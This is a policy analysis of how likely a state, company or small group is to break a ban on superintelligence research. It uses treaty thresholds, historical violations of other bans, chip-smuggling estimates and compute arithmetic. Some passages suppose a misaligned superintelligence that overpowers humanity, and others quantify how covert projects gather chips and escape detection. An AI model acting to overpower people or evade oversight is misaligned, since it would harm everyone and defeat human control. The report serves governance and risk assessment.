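# The Risk That a Rogue Actor Resumes Banned AI Research, and How to Assess It

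## What a ban on AI research would cover and who might break it

In this report, a ban on AI research is a national or international legal prohibition on research or training that lawmakers judge to lead toward superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several groups have drafted such bans since 2025. Most of them fear a system that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend, and that nobody could correct or switch off. A ban might hold for years among the governments that signed it and still fail because one rogue actor, meaning a state, company or group that violates the ban, resumes the research. The size of that risk depends on who would try, what they would need, whether anyone would find and stop them, and what the resulting system would do.

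### Why the proposals restrict research as well as chips

Developers make modern AI systems in training runs, in which specialised chips perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations to adjust the system's internal parameters. Each operation is a FLOP, and the total measures the size of the run. Chips are physical, expensive and made by only a few firms, so regulators can count them. Ideas are much harder to regulate, and the people who propose restricting them mostly do so reluctantly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose restricting research in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, although they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

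Scher and colleagues reason that a system's capability depends on both the amount of computation and how well the training methods use it. They rely on an estimate that better methods, known as algorithmic progress, cut the computation needed for a given capability by roughly a factor of three a year. If a treaty capped only computation, a run just under the legal limit would therefore yield a more capable system each year. To hold capability still, inspectors would have to lower the cap every year and watch ever smaller collections of chips, eventually down to home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

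Steady erosion of a chip limit would give some warning. Scher and colleagues worry more about a sudden improvement in methods, or a new approach to AI that needs few chips, because either could make the limit ineffective before anyone revised it.

Restricting research alone also fails, because a developer could run published methods on more chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, therefore pairs research restrictions with chip limits and treats neither as sufficient. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that better chips, and training methods that tolerate slow connections between machines, let the same computation fit into smaller or more scattered facilities. Chip design and distributed training are on the list of restricted topics for that reason. Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future work how much a research ban would slow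 these advances. This matters a good deal because chip limits would become less effective over time if banned research continued.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The text by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is detailed enough to serve as the worked example. In it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. An Executive Council, at first just those two countries, would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would monitor chips and training and keep the technical definitions up to date.

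The draft sorts training runs by compute threshold, the amount of computation above which a rule applies. It prohibits any run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand, hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and wait for approval. The Technical Body can then pause the run if it finds something alarming. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, has its own cap of 10^23 FLOP. Any training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so this lower cap covers every frontier model that exists when the agreement takes effect.

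These limits are low by present standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the prohibited level. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft mentions an estimate that about 30 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the earliest being GPT-4. The draft would let people keep using existing models but forbid making new ones at that scale.

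The chip rules measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Owners of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to move it into a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI likens a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. The limit is meant to make large training runs slow outside monitored facilities. At their rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would take them two years without a pause, and longer in practice because real training runs fall well short of rated speed. The same cluster would reach the 10^23 FLOP cap on post-training sooner, in about ten weeks at rated speed.

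The research rules are more loosely defined. Article VIII covers methods that would significantly advance general-purpose AI toward superintelligence or sharply cut the computation it needs, along with distributed training, more efficient AI chips and ways of fabricating them. Representatives of the signatories would staff the Technical Body's Research Controls division, which would sort work in these areas into banned research, which nobody may do, and controlled research, which stays legal under monitoring. (Scher's 2026 paper uses "restricted research" for the banned kind alone.) Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation stay open to research. Training runs in the monitored band may use only techniques on an approved list. In an emergency, the Technical Body's Director-General can act alone to change a threshold or the boundary of banned research for thirty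 days, after which the Executive Council must agree to the change.

Nobody has settled exactly where that edge should lie, and Scher's later paper leaves the question open. The choice matters to an assessor because a narrow list of banned topics permits more research that would shorten a rogue actor's path, while a broad one turns more researchers into potential offenders.

The governing structure is unsettled too. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), keeps the same training limits but replaces the two-country council with a fifteen-member council that decides most matters by majority. This difference directly affects the risk because, under the two-country version, a surprise inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, the two states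 best placed to run a covert project (banned research that a rogue actor carries out in secret). To compensate, Scher and colleagues have each of the two countries check the other with its own intelligence services.

### How other proposals set the limits

Three other proposals from 2025 give numerical thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table below follows Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of the thresholds. Some of them limit a cluster's speed, measured in FLOP per second. The conversions to H100-equivalents are approximate and assume that one H100 performs 10^15 FLOP per second.

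| Proposal | Training run prohibited above | Training run licensed or monitored above | Cluster prohibited above | Cluster licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (post-training: 10^23) | 10^22 FLOP | not set | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | not set | not set | not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100) |
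| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000) |

Miotti and colleagues also require a licence for post-training, but the trigger is any modification that raises a model's capabilities, whatever the FLOP count.

The strictest cap on training, 10^24 FLOP, is a thousandth of the most permissive, 10^27 FLOP. If methods improved threefold a year, algorithmic progress would take a little over six years to make up that difference. The choice of cap therefore partly determines which rogue actors an assessor has to worry about. Under the higher cap, lawful developers keep working much closer to the point where training becomes dangerous, so one that defects has less distance to cover. Under the lower cap, a violator starts further back, but the authorities have to account for far more chips. None of the drafters knows where the dangerous point is.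 Scher and colleagues say so and give it as their reason for setting the cap low.

### The law in December 2026

As of December 2026, no country is known to have enacted such a ban, and no treaty contains one. The closest thing is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is broader than MIRI's because it includes systems that only match human performance.

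The proposed penalties include prison terms of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for organisations, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* also reports a ten-year exclusion from the industry for individual employees and a threshold for "advanced AI" that the new department could revise.

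It is doubtful that any of this will become law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won a majority, and Sanders intends to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. But President Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams reported in *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The federal government does have a process, created by an executive order in June, through which developers can share models with it before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes this process as voluntary.

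In the same speech, Trump ordered that American documents use the term "super intelligence" for all AI, so headlines about an "SI" accord seldom concern superintelligence in the older sense.

Talks between Washington and Beijing have produced no limit on training or research either. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by the US Treasury Secretary's account, agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the point. Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting adds little detail, as the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) observes in *Trump on superintelligence*. The same post describes an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, which warned that AI could threaten human survival but did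 not call for slowing down. A mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of serious AI incidents was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). MIRI sketches a path to adoption in which such channels come well before any negotiated limit on training.

No one has passed a ban on AI research, so assessors have no violations to count. They have to estimate the risk under a hypothetical ban, using evidence from other prohibitions.

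### Who might break it

Scher's 2026 paper considers three kinds of violator. The most formidable is a state running a covert superintelligence project, similar to the Manhattan Project. The project would have excellent security and perhaps hidden data centres, and inspectors might not know it existed.

Established AI developers, such as Scher's examples of OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect, pose nearly the opposite problem. Inspectors know where these developers are, and most of them obey the law most of the time. But they would keep much of what a violation requires, including chips and skilled staff, because this type of ban lets them continue serving existing models. Inspectors would find it hard to tell what the staff are working on, especially where permitted work closely resembles banned work.

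Academics and small groups with few resources, some perhaps driven by ideology, might also break a ban. Scher expects them to progress slowly and with many contributors, or through a new approach to AI, "if at all". That seems right for the early years of a ban but is less safe to assume later because, as Koopmanschap and Barten stress, each fall in the computation needed to build a dangerous system puts one within reach of more people.

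The list leaves out states that do the research openly, and an assessor who counted only secret projects would underestimate the risk. Scher's paper is about verification, which is of little use against a government that isn't hiding anything, but the 2025 draft names countries outside the agreement as one of its main threats. A member could also withdraw on twelve months' notice. A country that never signed breaks no promise by building what members have agreed not to build, but the danger is the same. The draft would deny non-members AI chips and allow sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

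### Why one violator might be enough

Most prohibitions can be useful despite some cheating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not keep nuclear weapons from India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea, but people still generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban on superintelligence must be judged more strictly, because if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die, regardless of who builds it or why. The annotated treaty on their book's website treats a single superintelligence held by one non-signatory as comparable to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". Scher and colleagues write that a breakout "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

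The argument depends on several premises, and people who accept one often reject another. A project that breaks the ban must be able to reach superintelligence despite a shortage of chips and staff. The system it builds must be misaligned. That system must be able to overpower everyone else, including governments that obeyed the ban and so have nothing comparable. The damage must also be irreversible, so that nobody can learn from the first failure.

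The drafters' Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. By that definition, one such system is enough if it turns on people, but it remains open whether a rogue actor would manage to build one and whether it would turn on people. The same article presumes that anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That is a sensible rule for inspectors, who can't wait for proof of intent, but it doesn't help an assessor estimate how often an illegal run would produce superintelligence.

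The premise about misalignment divides experts most. Scher and colleagues think misalignment is likely, but they also report that many specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. At that figure, one violator would create roughly a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone, which they still consider bad enough to justify the agreement. The usual objection to the premise that nobody could resist is that societies adapt to dangerous technologies by building defences. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, are cheap to mount and nearly impossible to defend against, and that even defences that eventually succeed may lag for a time. Their reply is plausible but brief and general, so it better supports a high probability that nobody could resist than a certainty.

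The argument is that the harm from a finished project is so large that even a small chance of one deserves attention, but it includes no estimate of that chance.

### The questions an assessor has to answer

An assessor estimates that chance by following a project from start to finish. The attempt rate, *a*, is the expected number of new banned projects per year that have the means to finish. Hobbyists who could never finish add nothing to *a*, however many there are, but one determined government might add a great deal.

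Completion time, *T*, is the number of years a project would need to build a dangerous system if nobody stopped it. It depends on the project's chips and staff and on published knowledge, so *T* would be very different for a covert state project than for a small group of academics. It would fall for both if algorithmic progress continued.

The finding rate, *f*, is the rate per year at which others discover a running project. At a rate of 0.2 a year, discovery would take five years on average, which helps much more if the project needs ten years than if it needs two. A discovered project may still continue, because the authorities may disbelieve the evidence or argue over it, or a powerful state may refuse to stop. The stopping probability, *s*, is the chance that someone halts a discovered project in time.

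If nobody does, the remaining factor is the harm probability, *q*, which is the chance that a finished project leads to catastrophe through a misaligned system. Yudkowsky and Soares put *q* close to one. This probability excludes another kind of disaster, in which a rogue actor keeps control of a superintelligence and uses it to dominate everyone else.

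## Estimating how often someone would try

With no violations to count, an assessor can start from the people who could resume banned research and estimate how likely each of them is to do it. This reasoning comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take a certain step alone, and each judges its value independently and with some error. If the step is harmful, most members will recognize this and hold back, but the one who overestimates its value most may go ahead, and the others' caution won't prevent the harm. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, gets worse as the group grows.

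### Multiplying people by probabilities

If N people could act and each does so with probability p, the chance that none of them acts is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose that 10,000 researchers could resume banned work and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year. The expected number of attempts is N × p, or one a year. The chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. It is below 100 per cent because some years would have two or three attempts and others none.

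A group of 10,000 is plausible, since Scher puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands and leans toward tens of thousands. But p is only a convenient round number, and the expected number of attempts is proportional to it. At 1 in a million, the same 10,000 people would produce one attempt a century. A survey could hardly distinguish the two values, because at either one almost everyone would truthfully answer that they would never do it.

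Bostrom and colleagues derive p from the size of people's errors. In their main example, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the step's true value is −1. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good idea, and with four people the chance that somebody acts is about a half. For p to be as low as 1 in 10,000 in this model, the true value would have to be about 3.7 standard deviations below zero. Hardly anyone could misjudge a step that harmful. But experts disagree widely about how dangerous superintelligence is, so honest misjudgement alone could push p well above 1 in 10,000. The model also leaves out selfish motives, and real violators may want money or power.

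A ban has to lower p by other means, mainly people's habit of obeying the law. Bostrom and colleagues propose several norms, including deference to existing laws and institutions when universal deference would lift the unilateralist's curse. They add that national laws can recreate the problem among countries, since the country that judges the step most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

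Researchers read the same papers and hear the same rumours, so their decisions aren't independent, and the simple formula leaves this out. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody is tempted, and that in the tenth a report of cheating by a rival power raises p to 1 in 1,000. The long-run average is still one attempt a year, but the chance of any attempt in a given year is only 10 per cent, and the authorities would face about ten attempts at once after a long quiet spell.

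The other feature is that few people could do this work alone, so N should count the groups able to decide on a project, which are far fewer than the researchers. Bostrom and colleagues use the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations in an example about cooling the climate. If each of twenty states had a 1 per cent chance a year of starting a covert AI project, the expected number of new projects would be 0.2 a year, and the chance of at least one in a given year would be 18 per cent. The 1 per cent is as much a guess as the 1 in 10,000 was, so an assessor needs some evidence from outside the model.

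### What happened under earlier bans

The most thoroughly studied case is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or transfer such weapons. Britain's original draft would also have banned research and set up a system of verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions, according to slides from the University of Maryland's centre for security studies (CISSM 2013). *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates the Soviet decision to build a large new programme on genetic engineering to between 1969 and 1971, so the government had decided on the violation before it signed the convention.

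Biopreparat, the nominally civilian organisation that did much of the work, had 25,000 employees in the 1980s, according to The Spectator (1993). Officially, few of them knew its purpose. CISSM reports that at one institute only 30 of the 4,200 staff had the clearance to know the work was offensive, although a senior scientist in the programme thought any adult would have guessed.

Outsiders also saw signs of the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. American officials protested several times, and Soviet officials lied about the cause. The programme stayed hidden until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain (Zilinskas puts this in March, CISSM in October). According to the Federation of American Scientists, the programme he revealed was ten times larger than British or American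 intelligence had estimated. Even then, Soviet leaders debated how to handle the cover-up, according to History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010). President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union signed the convention and about seventeen after it took effect.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, ran a much smaller operation. Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 forbade altering the genes of embryos intended for pregnancy, but they carried no specific criminal penalty. He edited embryos with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, and one patient gave birth to twin girls in 2018. A third child followed. The project had run for about two years when a reporter at MIT Technology Review found its registration documents in November 2018. He had been preparing to announce the births himself. Several foreign scientists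 already knew that he planned to create gene-edited babies but had not made this public. A Chinese court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally, found that they had sought fame and profit, and sentenced him to three years in prison.

The religious sect Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers in Japan, but only a small core, several with science degrees, worked on weapons. Japan had outlawed biological weapons in 1982 to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention. Aum began trying to make them in 1990 and failed. It then turned to sarin, a nerve agent that Japan did not specifically outlaw until 1995. In March of that year, its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The weapons work had gone on for about five years, and the police had not stopped it even after a sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto the previous summer.

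People do seem to have held back in other fields. Researchers in Scotland announced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Dozens of countries have since banned human cloning, and nobody has verified the birth of a human clone. A company founded by members of a religious movement claimed to have produced one in 2002 but never provided evidence.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a shorter case of restraint. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted well under a year, until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. The scientists had imposed it on themselves and expected it to end. It did not bind the Soviet leadership, which, by Zilinskas's account, had ordered priority for military biotechnology in a secret edict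 of 1971. An observer in 1975 would have recorded perfect restraint among the scientists who had agreed to the pause, but would not have known about the Soviet weapons programme.

### Turning counts into rates

An assessor who knows of k violations in Y years can estimate the yearly rate by dividing (k + 0.5) by Y. Two violations in 50 years give 2.5/50, or 0.05 a year, which is one every 20 years. The extra half comes from a standard statistical method for rare events. It matters most when k is zero, because plain division would then give a rate of zero, which a few decades without a known violation can't establish. The estimate is still imprecise. In the example above, a 90 per cent range for the true rate runs from about 0.01 to 0.11 a year.

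The table applies the method to the precedents, with 2026 as the final year.

| What the assessor counts | Violations (k) | Years (Y) | Rate a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons: the Soviet Union only | 1 | 51 | 0.03 |
| Biological weapons: the Soviet Union and Aum | 2 | 51 | 0.05 |
| The same, with South Africa and Iraq | 4 | 51 | 0.09 |
| Births from edited embryos since the arrival of CRISPR in 2012 | 1 | 14 | 0.11 |
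| Births of human clones since 1997 | 0 | 29 | 0.02 |

South Africa ran a secret chemical and biological programme in the 1980s while it was a party to the convention. Iraq had signed but not ratified when it built biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. Whether to count Iraq depends on the definition used, and an assessor of an AI ban would have to make the same choice about states that sign but delay ratification.

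The choice of which years to count matters as much. China banned the editing of embryos for pregnancy in 2003, but there was little prospect of anyone doing it before CRISPR, so the years before 2012 provide almost no evidence of obedience. The cloning record has a similar weakness, because nobody cloned a monkey by Dolly's method until late 2017, and difficulty may explain much of the earlier absence of human cloning. If the count starts in 2018, half a violation in eight years gives 0.06 a year, more than three times the figure in the table, even though neither period has any known births of human clones.

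Hidden violations bias all these rates down. If only half of all violations come to light, the true rate is twice the measured one. Late discovery lowers the measured rates further. A state programme that began after 2009 and stayed secret for as long as the Soviet one would not yet appear in the record, so 51 years of history amount to roughly 34 years of useful observation. With two violations, the estimate then rises from 0.05 to 0.07 a year. Even the Soviet case, the best studied, may not be over. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, the historians of that programme, think Russia may still keep parts of an offensive programme.

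There is also a bias in the other direction, because people remember the bans that somebody broke. An assessor who starts from famous violations and works back to the rules will get too high a rate. The remedy is to choose a list of comparable bans before looking for breaches. Which bans are comparable is a matter of judgement. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, whereas the draft AI agreement of November 2025 has them, which is a reason to expect a lower rate under an AI ban. But armies doubted the value of germ weapons, while few people doubt the value of more capable AI, which is a reason to expect a higher rate.

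A single yearly rate also obscures the risk at the start of a ban. The Soviet Union expanded a programme that already existed, and it had decided to do so before the convention took effect. Established AI projects would be in the same position when a ban began. It is therefore better to estimate the chance that an existing project continues in secret separately from the rate at which new ones appear afterwards.

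For that later rate, the precedents support a starting range of perhaps 0.02 to 0.2 a year. The upper end assumes as many hidden violations as known ones. The attempt rate *a* may be lower, because it excludes projects that lack the means to finish, such as Aum's biological work. The range is well below the one attempt a year in the worked example. Among 10,000 researchers, an annual chance of only 1 in 200,000 each would produce 0.05 attempts a year.

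### Would a ban cut research to a few per cent?

Scher expects a ban to reduce total effort on frontier AI research to roughly 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, because offenders could go to prison, the work would carry a stigma and investors would withdraw. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe the ban will be enforced.

If 20,000 people do such research today and 1 to 10 per cent of that work continued illegally, it would be equivalent to the work of 200 to 2,000 people. This doesn't tell us how many attempts there would be, because a thousand people could work together in one state laboratory or each work alone. The total effort would be the same, but the risks would be very different.

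The precedents suggest that the guess for private researchers is, if anything, too high. Many laboratories around the world learned to use CRISPR, but only one team is known to have broken the rule against creating gene-edited babies by 2018. No one is known to have cloned a human. But these bans left scientists plenty of legal work with the same tools, and few investors had money at stake. A ban on the most lucrative part of a large industry would create a stronger incentive to disobey.

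For governments the guess could be far too low. After 1972 the United States no longer had an offensive biological weapons programme, while the Soviet one grew until it employed tens of thousands of people. The world's total effort on biological weapons may well have risen under the ban. An average hides this kind of split. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that every major state complies and 1 per cent of the research survives, and a 10 per cent chance that one state secretly continues with half of the original effort. The expected level is then about 6 per cent, which is well within Scher's range but far from both possible outcomes.

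Counting researchers may also overstate the fall. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. The threat of prison deters people, but a small group that kept its chips and a capable model could use them to replace much of the labour it lost. His 1 to 10 per cent is a reasonable guess about private researchers under credible enforcement, but a poor guide to what a determined government would do.

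### Motives and deterrents

States have the strongest motive to resume banned research when they are competing with a rival, and false beliefs about the rival are enough to create that motive. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might yield a bomb and at first decided to tell no one. When war came, he feared that Germany was building one and told colleagues, which started the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

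Soviet weapons scientists heard in KGB briefings that the United States was still making biological weapons, years after it had stopped. The Federation of American Scientists says an American deception campaign may have encouraged this belief. CISSM is more doubtful, noting that none of the available Politburo documents mentions the campaign and that no informant had heard of it.

Scientists who want funding can make a rivalry look worse than it is. Zilinskas gives much of the credit for the new Soviet programme to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who had influence with the leadership and wanted money for molecular biology, where the country had fallen behind. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Some officers had wanted to close the old programme as useless, so without him and one committed general, the new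 one might not have been approved. AI researchers whose field had just become illegal would have a similar reason to persuade their government that a rival was cheating. This account of the Soviet decision is partly inferred from interviews, since the records remain secret. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the historians could not settle why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons.

Little deterred the Soviet leaders. Zilinskas lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret among the reasons for starting it. CISSM reports that Britain and the United States asked to settle the matter quietly when they confronted Moscow in May 1990, and that Yeltsin later promised to dismiss the officials in charge but never did. The threat of prison means little to someone whose government orders them to break an international ban. To be deterred, a state would have to fear discovery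 and how other states would respond, and the Soviet case suggests that diplomatic protest alone would not be enough.

Companies would be drawn mainly by profit, and they are also the easiest to deter, because they need investors, have assets to lose, and can't openly sell a system that was illegal to build. Volkswagen is a precedent for how an established company might break the rules. From about 2009 to 2015, it sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. It was under pressure to meet a target, and it cheated within its legal business rather than setting up a secret one. A comparable AI developer would let permitted research drift into banned research, perhaps with managers telling themselves that the rule was unclear. Breaches of that sort may be much more common than new covert projects, and most would fall far short of producing a dangerous system.

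Among potential violators, the unilateralist's curse best describes academics and small groups, since many of them would act from conviction. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated and expects advanced AI to cure diseases may believe that the ban itself causes deaths. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments then knew, and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy did harm. A researcher can find respectable arguments for breaking a ban. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without society's consent has usually turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that this may be true historically, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures.

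Stigma and prison should still stop most of them. Scientists work for recognition, and they can't get it for banned results without confessing to a crime. He Jiankui thought the fame would be worth the risk. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to produce more gene-edited babies, but he is not known to have done so. Penalties do least to deter groups like Aum, which wanted the catastrophe that others were trying to prevent, but such groups are rare.

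Deterrence lowers each person's probability of acting, but the attempt rate also depends on how many people are able to act. If the law made every small group ten times less likely to try, but cheaper computing made ten times as many groups able to do the work, *a* would be unchanged.

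## Estimating what a banned project needs and how long it takes

A banned project needs chips, training methods and people who can use them. It can also start from a model someone else trained. Each of these can partly make up for a shortage of the others, since better methods reduce the number of chips needed and a capable model can do some of the work of a missing expert. Two violators with the same chips might therefore have very different completion times, *T*.

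### How long a training run takes

The length of a training run is the number of operations it requires divided by the speed of the cluster. Chips spend much of a real run waiting for data or for one another, so the table assumes 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. It also assumes that the whole cluster works day and night on one run, that the connections between chips are fast enough, and that the run succeeds the first time.

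| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 50,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 80 years |
| 500,000 | under 2 hours | 6 days | 19 months |

At this more realistic speed, the largest cluster that the November 2025 draft agreement leaves unregistered would need five years instead of two to complete a prohibited run. Ten thousand H100s could do a hundred times as much computation as that run requires in under a year.

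Nobody knows which column of the table applies. Developers have already trained models with around 10^26 FLOP without producing a superintelligence, so a violator using the same methods would presumably need more. The largest uncertainty in *T* is how much more computation it would need. The table covers only the final training run, but a project would first have to collect its chips, and it would use much of its computation on experiments and failed runs.

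### How many chips escape controls

American export controls provide some evidence of how many chips determined buyers can get despite the law. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's.

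The analysts estimated this figure in two ways. First, they added up the diverted or missing chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected, which accounts for much of the width of the final range. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which are close for estimates of an illegal trade. But two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged total, and courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

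At the speed assumed above, 660,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in less than five days, and 1 per cent of them could do it in just over 14 months. However, these chips belong to many buyers, who can resell them legally inside China, and a ban would make large unregistered clusters illegal to own as well as to import. The estimate is therefore better evidence of how badly sales controls can leak than of how many chips one covert project could gather.

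A government also has easier ways to get chips than smuggling. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand and may refuse to let anyone count the ones in military data centres. This is another reason to treat projects that exist when a ban begins separately from those that start later. A state that prepared for a year might have hundreds of thousands of chips on the first day, whereas a small group starting in the tenth year would have to find them in a closely watched market.

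### What it takes to improve the methods

A violator who can't get more chips can look for methods that need fewer, but testing those methods also takes chips. To find out how many, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a mass of text. All of them had been used in two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models on which those two build. Where the original papers gave enough detail, Barnett added up the computation in each innovation's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

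About half of the 36 would have been possible on 8 H100s. A limit of about 10^21 FLOP on total computation, roughly what it took to train GPT-2 in 2019, would also have allowed about half. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. At the speed assumed in the table, 16 H100s could complete about 200 projects of 10^21 FLOP in a year, so small groups could still run many experiments under the draft agreement's chip limit.

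Nine of the innovations needed almost no total computation, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. They could still require a lot of hardware for a short time. Testing ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett counted only published experiments. Researchers surely ran others that failed, so the true totals were higher, perhaps by a lot. But researchers with plenty of chips don't try hard to save computing power, and they could probably have done the same work with less. The catalogue omits post-training methods and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret. Barnett works at MIRI, which favours restricting research as well as chips, and his result supports that position. But anyone can check his figures against the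 original papers, and a twofold error would barely change the conclusion, because the requirements range over several orders of magnitude.

The more important weakness is that the requirements are rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the total computation used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1-fold. If that continued to 2028, the median innovation of this kind would take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A group with 16 H100s could then test one such idea in five years. A tight chip limit would therefore slow future research more than it would have slowed the research in the catalogue, unless people turned to ideas that need less computation to test, which Barnett thinks they might.

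A group can also invent a method without learning whether it works in a full-size training run. Scher reports that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that several of the most consequential innovations give different benefits in small and large runs. Their main example is the transformer, whose advantage over the designs it replaced grows with the size of the run. This fits with Barnett's result. A small group could have invented the transformer, but it could not have found out how much the design helps in large runs, and it would have gained much less from using it.

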